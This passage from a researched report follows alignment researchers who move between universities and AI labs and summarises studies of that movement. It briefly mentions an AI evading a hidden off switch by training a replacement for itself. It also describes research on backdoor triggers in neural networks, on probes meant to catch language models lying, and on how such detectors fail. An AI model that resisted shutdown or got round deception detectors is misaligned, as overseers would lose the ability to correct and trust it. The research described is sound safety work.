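He was also freer to speak than most of the people leaving. OpenAI had been making departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it, or lose the shares they had already earned. Aaronson was a temporary contractor with no shares and, as far as he knew, no such agreement. He mostly used this freedom to defend his colleagues. He wrote that he had never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at safety, though he acknowledged that he had mostly met people who cared about it. He also left open whether good intentions would be enough if the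 incentives were bad.

Aaronson returned to teaching in autumn 2024. The courses he has listed since then are all on quantum topics, so his time at OpenAI has affected his research more than his teaching. In spring 2025, he announced a grant from Open Philanthropy to build a group of students and postdocs at UT Austin to work on theoretical computer science motivated by alignment. According to Good Ventures, the grant recommended for this kind of research was $1.65 million over three years. Two of his doctoral students and several undergraduates were already working on such problems, some of them closely with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Aaronson also wanted the group to act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theoretical problems.

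One of its topics, hidden backdoors, comes from Aaronson's time at OpenAI. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how to build a secret trigger into a simple neural network. Finding the trigger, even with full access to the network, would mean solving a problem that computer scientists had failed to solve efficiently for decades. They saw this as a danger, but Aaronson saw that developers could use the same trick to install an off switch that the AI could not find and remove. The proof covered only two-layer networks, and an AI that suspected it had a trigger might get around it without finding it, for example by training a replacement for itself.

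Aaronson's former doctoral students show how an academic field can sustain itself. Of the 16 graduates he lists, eight are professors and none is at a frontier lab. By comparison, only three of the 16 graduates of Berkeley's CHAI are professors. This comparison slightly overstates academia's ability to retain researchers, because most of Aaronson's graduates trained in quantum computing and complexity theory, where frontier labs have had less reason to hire. He lists another eight doctoral students but doesn't indicate which of them work on alignment, and it is too early to know whether they will follow the same path.

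### Madry's move from catastrophic risks to reasoning

Madry's university research was closer to safety than Aaronson's. He first worked on fast graph algorithms, sometimes with Christiano, then turned to adversarial examples. These are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a neural network misclassifies them. His group trained neural networks on the most damaging alterations it could find so that the networks would learn to resist them. Madry lists no courses after spring 2023 on his MIT page.

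That year Madry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, according to The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The team tracked and tested for catastrophic risks from the most capable models. In May 2024, OpenAI put him on its new Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, began to chair the committee that September.

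By then Madry no longer ran Preparedness, the team he had founded. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning, according to a CNBC story republished by NBC Connecticut, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety, according to Shacknews' *OpenAI removes Aleksander Madry from safety executive role* (2024). According to *Obsolete*, however, his safety duties went to another team and OpenAI effectively gave them lower priority. Both accounts could be true, since research on reasoning can help with safety.

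Madry said he left OpenAI in 2026 for a new venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a short summary of a report by *The Verge*. The summary is not very reliable on dates, because it places his reassignment "last summer", which does not fit a departure in May 2026.

It is unclear whether Madry started the venture. In August 2026, his MIT page still listed him as on leave at OpenAI, though he may not have updated it. In November, Money.pl's *"Nikt nie jest przygotowany". Polak wrócił do OpenAI i ostrzega* (2026) called him a professor from MIT. The headline says that "a Pole has returned to OpenAI", which could mean either Madry or Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's Polish chief scientist, since the article involves both. Madry may have gone back to MIT, started his venture or even returned to OpenAI. He has kept his MIT title for more than three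 years after his last listed course, and there is no public sign yet of a new course or research group there that draws on his work at OpenAI.

### Barak's two part-time jobs

Barak worked on complexity theory and cryptography before turning to the foundations of machine learning. His CV lists his job at OpenAI under "Extended visits", starting in January 2024. According to his profile, he works on the company's alignment team. The profile also lists a January 2026 post on "confessions", a method in which a model answers a question and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Developers reward the report only for honesty, so the model gains nothing by using it to cover up a bad answer.

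Since autumn 2025, Barak has worked part-time at OpenAI and part-time at Harvard, where he is Catalyst Professor, according to his own page. Harvard SEAS's *Boaz Barak* lists him as co-director of undergraduate studies in the spring, and he was teaching in autumn 2026. His case shows that at least one frontier lab still agrees to real joint posts, despite Anasse Bari's impression that such posts have declined.

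Barak's CV does not show whether he was on leave before the part-time arrangement began. If he was on full leave from January 2024, he went part-time a few months before reaching Harvard's two-year limit. A joint post would then have let him keep both jobs.

Barak lists four current doctoral students. He is not looking for new students or postdocs to advise on his own, but he may co-advise some with a colleague.

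### What Harvard's AI safety course teaches

Barak's largest contribution to Harvard since joining OpenAI is probably CS 2881R, the university's first course on AI safety, which he began teaching in autumn 2025. Harvard and MIT students had to complete an assignment to apply, as he explained in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025).

Barak's syllabus for *CS 2881R* (2025) starts with how companies train language models and how attackers get around their safeguards. Later classes cover the rules companies write for their models, AI that improves itself, deception, and methods for examining a model's internal workings. Other classes cover the economy, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses.

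A group of students was to present an experiment at each class. One experiment would test the reverse of emergent misalignment, which Grosse also studies and in which narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour. Students would train a model on answers from a "good persona" and test whether it also behaved better on unrelated tasks. Another experiment would give models impossible tasks or conflicting goals to see whether they lied. Students did original research for their final projects. One team, listed on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied how a model can pick up a preference, such as liking owls, from another model's lists of numbers.

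In the evaluation by Harvard FAS (2025), students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department, although only 35 of the 65 students answered that question. The head teaching assistant published the course materials and advice for other universities in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*.

Some of the reading came from universities, including a paper by Hadfield-Menell and his Berkeley advisers, but none of the visiting speakers did. The 2025 schedule names ten guest lecturers: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and one each from Google DeepMind and the research organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak explained that he had more success inviting OpenAI staff and knew better which of them would suit the course. Students therefore learned about current practice from people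 who were doing it, but apart from Barak himself, they met few people making a career of alignment at a university.

Barak disclosed his job at OpenAI in the syllabus and told students whom to contact if they had concerns about it. He said he would consider the course a great success if its graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at universities, governments and OpenAI's competitors.

The course ran again in autumn 2026, with a wider range of speakers. According to the lecture notes on Barak's blog, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones spoke about the economy, and Daniel Kokotajlo and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke about AI that improves itself. Barak's job at OpenAI evidently did not stop him from inviting Kokotajlo, a former employee and one of the company's best-known critics, whose refusal to sign its non-disparagement agreement helped bring the practice to light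 in 2024.

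## Philosophers who joined the labs, and a researcher who went the other way

Ben Levinstein, Harvey Lederman and Sydney Levine came to alignment from outside computer science. Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, went on leave to Anthropic and decided to stay. Lederman, a philosopher at UT Austin, joined Anthropic in 2026 and also teaches at NYU. Levine, a psychologist, moved from a research job at Google DeepMind to a faculty post at NYU, and still works for DeepMind part-time.

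### How Levinstein's leave became permanent

Levinstein works on epistemology and decision theory, which deal with what it is rational to believe and to choose. He still had his Illinois title when he gave a talk in February 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *Ben Levinstein / Belief and trust in AI*. The following month, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) listed him among the philosophers at Anthropic. *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, a post on Leiter Reports, a blog about the philosophy profession, explains that he had been on leave at the company and would leave Illinois "this fall" to continue there.

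It is unclear when the leave began, and neither Levinstein nor Illinois seems to have confirmed publicly that he has now resigned. If he has, he gave up his university post, which Bowman, Grosse, Dragan and Barak have all avoided doing. The blog's author wondered whether he was the first tenured philosopher to leave for an AI company. A reader pointed to Lisa Miracchi Titus, who had earlier given up a tenured post to work at Meta.

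### Testing what a language model believes

Before he joined Anthropic, Levinstein worked on whether researchers could build a lie detector for language models. Asking a model what it believes isn't enough, because training also shapes its answer. But if researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal state, they could detect when it says something it believes is false. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who was then at the University of California, Irvine, tested two methods for reading beliefs this way in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that neither worked.

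Both methods use a probe. As a language model processes a sentence, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The probe is a small separate network that receives only the list for the last word and learns to turn it into a score between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

The first method came from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained probes on thousands of simple statements they had labelled true or false. To check that a probe had learned something more general than facts about cities or animals, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b and got accuracies between 69 and 97 percent. Then they tried negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

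| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences on a new subject | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences, after training on ordinary sentences about other subjects | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, after training on the ordinary versions and on negations from the other column's subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three of the model's later layers. Guessing would score about 50 percent, and most of the probes in the second row did worse. But they weren't simply ignoring the word "not", because a probe that did so would get a negated fact wrong whenever it got the original right, and would score only about 18 percent. The probes had apparently learned a mixture of features that tracks truth in ordinary sentences and partly reverses in negated ones.

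The second method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Collin Burns of Berkeley and three colleagues had introduced it in 2022. It uses pairs of opposite sentences, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and assumes that a model which represents one as true represents the other as false. If the probe gives the two sentences scores *p* and *q*, training minimises

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

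The first term is smallest when the scores add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every sentence a score of 0.5. It is 0.25 when both scores are 0.5, 0.16 when they are 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The probe therefore learns to give extreme scores however unsure the model is, so at best it shows which sentences the model accepts, not how confident it is.

The formula has no term for truth, so a probe can reach a loss of almost zero by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes usually did this. In one layer, the average score was 0.99 for ordinary sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, and the probe's accuracy was 57 percent on a test where the lowest possible accuracy is 50 percent. Burns's team had adjusted the numbers to hide which sentence contained the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann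 made the same adjustment, but it didn't work on their sentences.

Burns and his colleagues had often reached more than 80 percent using longer texts such as film reviews, but only 62 percent on GPT-J, the one model they tested that had the same basic design as GPT and LLaMA. So the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

### Why a better probe might still not detect beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann expected more varied training data to improve the results on negation, but they doubted that it would solve the problem, because a probe can learn to detect something that merely correlates with truth.

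Researchers can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of. Nearly all of these are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. A probe that had learned to detect "true and commonly believed" would pass every test researchers could give it, but it might fail on the sentences they can't check themselves, which are the ones they need a lie detector for. Bowman had raised the same difficulty in his founding post at NYU, about a model that learns to say whatever its developers believe.

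Dropping the labels doesn't help, because other properties are just as consistent as truth. For any sentence,

Pr(true and commonly believed) + Pr(false or not commonly believed) = 1

The same equation holds if any other property replaces "commonly believed". Logical consistency can rule out some wrong answers, but it isn't enough to identify truth.

They also argued that even a perfectly accurate probe might not be reading the model's beliefs. Suppose an uncle's stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing them, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, since he keeps buying the wrong stocks. A pattern inside a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann took this condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who also required that the pattern carry information about what it represents and be capable of misrepresenting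 it.

They did not conclude from this that language models have no beliefs. Critics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan had argued that a system that only predicts the next word has no use for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compared this to saying that an investor who cares only about profit has no beliefs about companies. Keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, and whether models do it is mostly a question for experiments. They suggested telling a model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, then checking whether a probe gives "The ball drawn is purple" a score of 0.4. This would test for degrees of belief, which can't be tested with sentences that are simply true or false.

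Goldstein and Levinstein answered further arguments that language models cannot represent the world, including the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything the models do. Levinstein's University of Illinois profile also lists a 2025 paper with Herrmann that proposes four standards for calling something inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use.

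### What later research found

Researchers have largely explained the failure on negation. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found that several models represent truth along two directions, each a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. True statements score higher than false ones on the first direction, whether or not they contain a "not". On the second, they score higher without a "not" and lower with one.

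Suppose an ordinary true statement scores 1 on both directions, and a negated true statement scores 1 on the first and −1 on the second. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences can't separate the two directions. If it happens to weight the second twice as heavily as the first, it scores the negated statement 1 − 2 = −1 and classifies it as false. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can isolate the first direction, and Bürger's team then classified simple statements with about 94 percent accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found a consistent truth direction in only some models, mostly the more capable ones.

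Deception is harder to detect than falsehood because a model can mislead people with true statements or be honestly mistaken. Apollo Research trained probes on a larger Llama model that caught at least 95 percent of deceptive answers in its tests while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary chats. Even so, its researchers did not think the probes were good enough to rely on. One reason for caution is that researchers often validate such detectors on data much like the data they were trained on, as the forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* points out.

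The negation problem turned out to be fixable, but the more general objection still applies, and two papers from 2026 also support it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues for probes that target particular kinds of deception instead of one general detector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* is about failures in role-play and about spurious correlations, which were Levinstein and Herrmann's main worry three years earlier. Role-play is hard for lie detectors to handle because a model playing a liar at a user's request says false things without deceiving anyone.

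### What Illinois lost

Levinstein and Herrmann did this work without help from a frontier lab. Anyone with research access could run LLaMA, Azaria and Mitchell shared their data and code, and the Center for AI Safety lent its computing cluster. Open Philanthropy paid for part of Levinstein's time, so he was independent of the companies but not of the foundations that fund much of alignment research. He and Herrmann wrote partly for alignment researchers, and posted a version, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, on LessWrong, a forum that many of them read.

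Their choice of test reflects their training as philosophers. In formal theories of belief, anyone who accepts a sentence should reject its negation, so negation was the natural place to start. Engineers could have run the same experiment, but the two teams that invented the methods hadn't tested them on simple sentences of this kind.

Illinois has lost someone who could find flaws in other people's methods. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as professors and students leave universities, society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. Levinstein's case fits that worry only partly, because the methods he criticised came from other academics, not from Anthropic. At Anthropic he can presumably test detectors on models that outsiders can't examine. The loss would be more serious if he found that one of the company's own detectors didn't work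 and couldn't publish the result. There is no sign of that so far, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear of it.

### Lederman's three universities and companies

*The Atlantic* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had hired Lederman, the UT Austin philosopher. He announced that he was joining "to work on alignment and character", according to Daily Nous, which listed the move on July 6. "Character" here means the values and manner that Anthropic trains Claude to have. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who came from Open Philanthropy rather than a university, joined Anthropic to work on the same subject in November 2025, as he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

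At the time of the announcement, Lederman was on leave from Texas and teaching at NYU, where he said he would go on teaching. He had accepted a senior post at NYU a year earlier, due to start in 2026–27, according to Leiter Reports' *Lederman from Texas to NYU* (2025). Because he accepted it before Anthropic was publicly involved, his leave from Texas probably had more to do with NYU than with Anthropic.

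Harvey Lederman may not have resigned from the University of Texas at Austin yet, since his page on its website still listed him as a professor in late July 2026. The length of his leave and how he divides his time between NYU and Anthropic are not public.

He also wrote about AI before he took the job. With the linguist Kyle Mahowald, he examined the view that a language model is like a library, which passes on what people have written but has no thoughts of its own. They found this view harder to defend when a model invents a name and uses it to refer to something, because no earlier author gave the name its meaning. His essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* first appeared on Scott Aaronson's blog, and *Life & Letters*, a UT Austin magazine, ran it in April 2026.

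If Lederman keeps teaching, NYU will have a philosopher who also knows how a company decides what its model should value. Students could learn from that if he is free to discuss it. Some critics see the hiring of philosophers as "ethics-washing", according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*. The best response would be an example of a philosopher changing a decision about Claude. Lederman has been at Anthropic too briefly for outsiders to judge whether he has done so.

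### Levine's move from DeepMind to NYU

Levine earned a doctorate in psychology at Rutgers, was a postdoc at Harvard and MIT, and worked on AI safety at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. She then became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. While she was there, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Sydney Levine* page listed spring 2026 as the start date for her job at NYU. She is now an assistant professor in NYU's psychology department, where she has her own lab, and a part-time visiting research scientist at DeepMind.

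Levine did not break with the company, and her move is closer to a joint appointment than to a return like Aaronson's. She had no tenured post waiting for her and started a new faculty career after working at a frontier lab. That is stronger evidence that people can move from labs to universities than a professor's return from leave.

Her group studies how people make moral judgments and how to build AI systems that respect the variety of human values. One of her main questions is how people know when to break a rule. In a 2024 paper, she and four colleagues argued that people sometimes decide by imagining what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. For example, most people think it is wrong to enter a neighbour's house without permission, but if a pipe has burst and the neighbour can't be reached, they can be fairly sure the neighbour would say yes. They found that neither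 fixed rules nor a simple comparison of outcomes could explain participants' judgments in their experiments.

An AI assistant faces the same problem whenever its instructions don't fit the situation. If it follows every rule literally, it will sometimes do what nobody wants, but if it breaks rules whenever the outcome looks better, people can't rely on it. Psychologists can measure when people think breaking a rule is acceptable. That doesn't settle when it should be acceptable, since people can agree on something unfair, and the experiments can't show whether a trained model will follow the same reasoning in a new case.

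Levine also worked on *Value Kaleidoscope*, a 2024 project that trained a model to list the values, rights and duties that bear on a decision. Someone thinking of lying to spare a friend's feelings, for example, must weigh honesty against kindness. Standard training on human ratings reduces such conflicts to a single score, a weakness that Casper, Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues had also criticised.

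Of the three, Levine has the best chance of helping to create a new field, because she can train psychology students in a subject that few psychology departments teach. But her lab is less than a year old and has not had time to produce a doctoral graduate. Philosophy may be developing a similar field. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls for philosophers to work alongside researchers who study the inside of neural networks, and cites Levinstein and Herrmann.

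Three people are too few to show which way most researchers are moving, especially since a hire at Anthropic attracts more attention than a return to teaching. The Daily Nous list left out the philosopher David Kinney, who mentioned in a comment on it that he had been a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024. He kept a university job throughout, first at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis.

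## What counts of researchers and papers show

The professors discussed so far are a small group, and several are well documented partly because they moved. Larger studies can show how common such moves are, what they pay and how often people come back. Two from spring 2026 cover AI or computer science as a whole, so their figures provide a baseline for comparison with the alignment cases.

### How economists linked papers to payrolls

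People who leave universities tend to publish less, so they are hard to track through their papers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by linking papers to employment records at the US Census Bureau, which cover more than 95 percent of private-sector jobs. They followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021.

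A paper gives its author's name and university but no date of birth or home address. The economists searched for everyone with a matching name who lived within 50 miles of the university. They also found the university in the Bureau's register of employers, then kept the person who had worked there within two years of the paper's publication. If three people called Wei Chen live near Pittsburgh and only one has worked at Carnegie Mellon, that one is almost certainly the author. The method identified 63 percent of author–paper pairs. It misses people who live far from the institution on their papers, and it works less well when a paper gives only an initial.

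Someone counts as an AI researcher if they publish most often in one of seven fields, including machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. "Academia" means a job at a university or college, and "industry" means any other job, including those at hospitals and safety non-profits as well as at Google. By this definition, 13 of the 16 CHAI graduates work in industry, although only eight work for companies. The share of all AI researchers in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

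### Pay, age and the chance of coming back

The pay gap between universities and industry grew fivefold at the top. These are the annual earnings of the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers, in 2015 dollars:

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

Most people who leave get far less than this, but the premium is still large. Three years after changing jobs, AI researchers who had gone into industry earned 63 percent more than comparable researchers who had moved between universities. Among scientists in general, the premium was 23 percent.

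The records end the year before ChatGPT appeared and leave out unexercised stock options, so the gap at the top is probably wider now. According to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Meta reportedly offered one researcher, the co-founder of a startup, $250 million over four years. One extreme offer is weak evidence of what a safety team pays, and none of these sources gives separate figures for alignment.

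Young AI researchers are far more likely to leave universities for industry. In 2021, 6.6 percent of those under 40 did so, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over. Both rates had roughly doubled since the start of the data. But Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers from their first paper, and many doctoral students are on a university payroll, so a student who publishes, graduates and joins Google can be counted as leaving academia. The rate for older researchers is a better guide to how often professors leave.

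After 2017, the share of young researchers leaving each year for companies that were more than 20 years old and had over 1,000 employees rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the share leaving for other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. The economists connect this with the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which favoured companies with a lot of data and computing power. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the rise may come from its recruits being counted in a different category, without any change in its hiring. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count among the older companies.

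About 70 percent of the researchers who left were still in industry five years later. This is the best available figure on returns, but it combines new graduates, who have no university job to go back to, with professors on leave, who do. Professors on leave probably return more often than others who left, but the economists could not separate them because the employment records don't show who is on leave.

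The professors interviewed by *Fortune* disagreed about whether joint posts are disappearing. In the same records, the share of AI researchers with a main job at a university and a second job outside academia rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. Among researchers in all fields, the share hardly changed. This suggests that part-time work for companies was growing before ChatGPT, but these figures don't cover the period afterwards, when Anasse Bari thinks companies began to insist on full-time commitment. The true share is higher because the records leave out contractors, as Scott Aaronson was at OpenAI.

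### Fewer papers and more patents

To find out how leaving a university for industry affects research, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who made that move with researchers of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Because both groups had decided to move, the difference between them should mostly reflect where they went.

Three years after the move, those who had gone into industry published 65 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison would predict. They also received 530 percent more patents, or about six times as many. The two percentages give a misleading impression of the exchange, because the researchers had hardly any patents to begin with. Before moving they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applying the estimated changes to those averages gives:

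2.09 × 0.35 ≈ 0.73 papers a year

0.06 × 6.3 ≈ 0.38 patents a year

The average leaver thus published about 1.4 fewer papers a year and gained about a third of a patent. Those who stayed in universities published more from the start, 3.39 papers a year, but the two groups followed similar trends before the leavers moved, as the method requires.

The economists call a move permanent if a person worked at universities for at least four years and then outside them for four years. This excludes a professor who returns after a two-year leave. It would include Samuel Bowman, if the data ran that late, because four years at Anthropic look the same in payroll records whether or not he keeps a title at NYU. The 65 percent figure therefore describes long stays, some of which may officially be leaves, and can't be applied to short stays like Aaronson's and Duvenaud's.

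### Whether publishing leads people out of universities

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used public career profiles to follow about 150,000 people around the world who had published at computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023. Among those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 26 percent were in tenure-track jobs three years later and 5 percent worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15 and 11 percent. The company figures include Google DeepMind, as part of Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

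Researchers with more AI papers were more likely to join the six companies. This doesn't prove that the papers got them the jobs. People who already want to work at Google may choose to write AI papers, and talented people may be good at both publishing and finding jobs. The ideal experiment would be to choose at random which papers get published, then track where their authors go.

The conference ICLR comes close to providing a natural experiment on how publishing a paper affects a researcher's career. It releases both accepted and rejected papers, along with the referees' scores. Referees rate each paper from 1 to 10, with 6 meaning a marginal acceptance. Editors accept most papers averaging above 6.5 and reject most below 5, but between those scores the decision depends a good deal on which editor handles the paper. When another leading conference, NeurIPS, had papers reviewed twice in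 2014, the second editor rejected 60 percent of those the first had accepted. If two researchers with similar records submit similar papers and only one gets in, much of the difference is due to luck, so comparing their later careers shows how much the publication helped.

Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Rejected authors had weaker papers on average and different backgrounds, so the economists gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones. For example, if 60 of 100 accepted authors were students but only 30 of 100 rejected authors were, giving each rejected student a weight of 2 and every other rejected author a weight of 4/7 would make the rejected group 60% students too. The actual weights matched the two groups on many characteristics at once, including referees' scores, age, education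 and previous jobs.

They then looked only at authors who did not yet work for the six companies. An accepted paper raised the chance of working for one of them by 2.9 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years, compared with about 2 points for academics in established jobs.

Even after the weighting, accepted papers scored an average of 0.38 points higher than rejected ones. They were probably a little better, and a recruiter who read them might have noticed, so the estimates may be slightly too high. The overall result is still convincing, because in the first year it hardly depends on how the economists matched the authors, and in later years it remains similar when they compare closely matched pairs.

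For alignment, this means that a university group can lose students to industry without trying to prepare them for it, because the conference papers a student needs to become a professor also attract companies. Among male students and postdocs, an accepted paper raised the chance of joining one of the six companies and had no positive effect on the chance of a tenure-track job. For women, it had no lasting effect on joining the companies and raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points within two years. The sample had only 728 women, and the economists suggest that universities may have been trying to hire more women. Still, people who publish well may stay in academia if universities compete for them.

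Miserocchi and colleagues also compared researchers who moved to the six companies with those who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the company researchers were publishing 57 percent fewer papers than expected from the comparison. The gap was 46 percent in AI and 65 percent in the rest of computer science. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas never appear each year because people choose these companies over universities.

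This estimate is weaker than the one for hiring because it doesn't use the ICLR decisions. People who later joined the companies were already publishing more AI papers, and their output was rising faster. The estimated loss is too high if they had been working unusually hard to get hired, and too low if their output would have kept rising. But Akcigit and colleagues found a similar fall using different data and a different comparison group, so there is little doubt that publishing drops by a large amount.

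The fall was smaller in natural language processing than in other parts of AI, and many alignment papers about language models appear at conferences in that field. Researchers who moved to the six companies also became more likely to write AI papers that ranked among the most cited.

### The professors who left in 2026

According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of those who left, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups.

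*The Atlantic* reported at least 22 professors in the 2026 wave, most of them on two-year leaves. It also found more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, in a rough count quoted by 爱范儿. These figures can't be compared directly with Gofman and Jin's because the companies now recruit from many fields besides AI. Two-year leaves that began in 2026 end in 2028, so most of the professors in that wave have not yet had to decide whether to go back.

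Jelani Nelson is one of the best-known cases. He stepped down as chair of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department to begin an "industrial leave", according to a university notice quoted in *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？*, a Chinese report on why prominent researchers join AI labs. The report also says Anthropic confirmed he was joining its pretraining team. It warns that describing every such move as a resignation makes the exodus look harder to reverse than it is. Nelson's leave is a good example, though he did not move into alignment.

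Few of the other professors named in news reports that year are clearly alignment researchers either. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarises a list that *The Information* published in July. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical, had been working on reinforcement learning for small open models. Maissam Barkeshli, a physicist, joined Anthropic. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois, who both went to Meta, are closer to safety because they worked together on DecodingTrust, a 2023 set of tests for problems such as bias and privacy leaks in GPT models.

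Some people also move into safety from unrelated subjects. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman joined OpenAI's safety division, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* report. He would count as an alignment researcher by his new job but not by his past papers. The companies have also been hiring economists, including OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke University.

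Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Business, is also worried about losing faculty to AI labs, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of the school's professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away for the year.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks most of his colleagues who went to AI labs on leave will stay there. He told *The Information* that academics ideally gain experience in industry and bring it back to their students. He doubts this will continue, because a professor used to a company's computing power would find it very hard to return to a university where graduate students have so little of it.

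Gonzalez's prediction fits the finding that 70 percent of those who left earlier were still in industry after five years, but it is a stronger claim, because the 70 percent includes graduates and people who resigned, while he is talking about professors who can have their old jobs back. He knows many of them personally, but he is one of those who stayed, and his department loses the people who leave. The alignment cases don't settle whether he is right, since Aaronson and Duvenaud returned, Levinstein decided to stay at Anthropic, and Bowman and Dragan have done neither.

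### Whether universities and companies study different safety problems

Even if most researchers leave, universities could keep their own tradition by studying different problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison so far between company and university research. It draws on 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

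The researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "alignment" and "bias". An OpenAI model then checked whether each paper was about safety or reliability, which left 1,178 papers. The model also sorted each one into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing, interpretability, and ethics and bias. To avoid counting shared papers twice, the researchers divided the credit by author. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper.

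Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias. Safety made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers, slightly more than the universities' 12 percent. Measured by citations, the companies' generative AI papers also had far more influence, averaging 78 citations each compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

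Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for subjects that matter once people are using a model. The table gives some results. For comparison, the universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of these papers classified as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
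| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect the risks of their products in use. The table supports this for misinformation, but less clearly for medicine and finance, because most of the papers on those subjects are not about safety and could include, for example, one on using a language model to summarise hospital records. All the subjects together made up only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities', so universities had not filled the gap.

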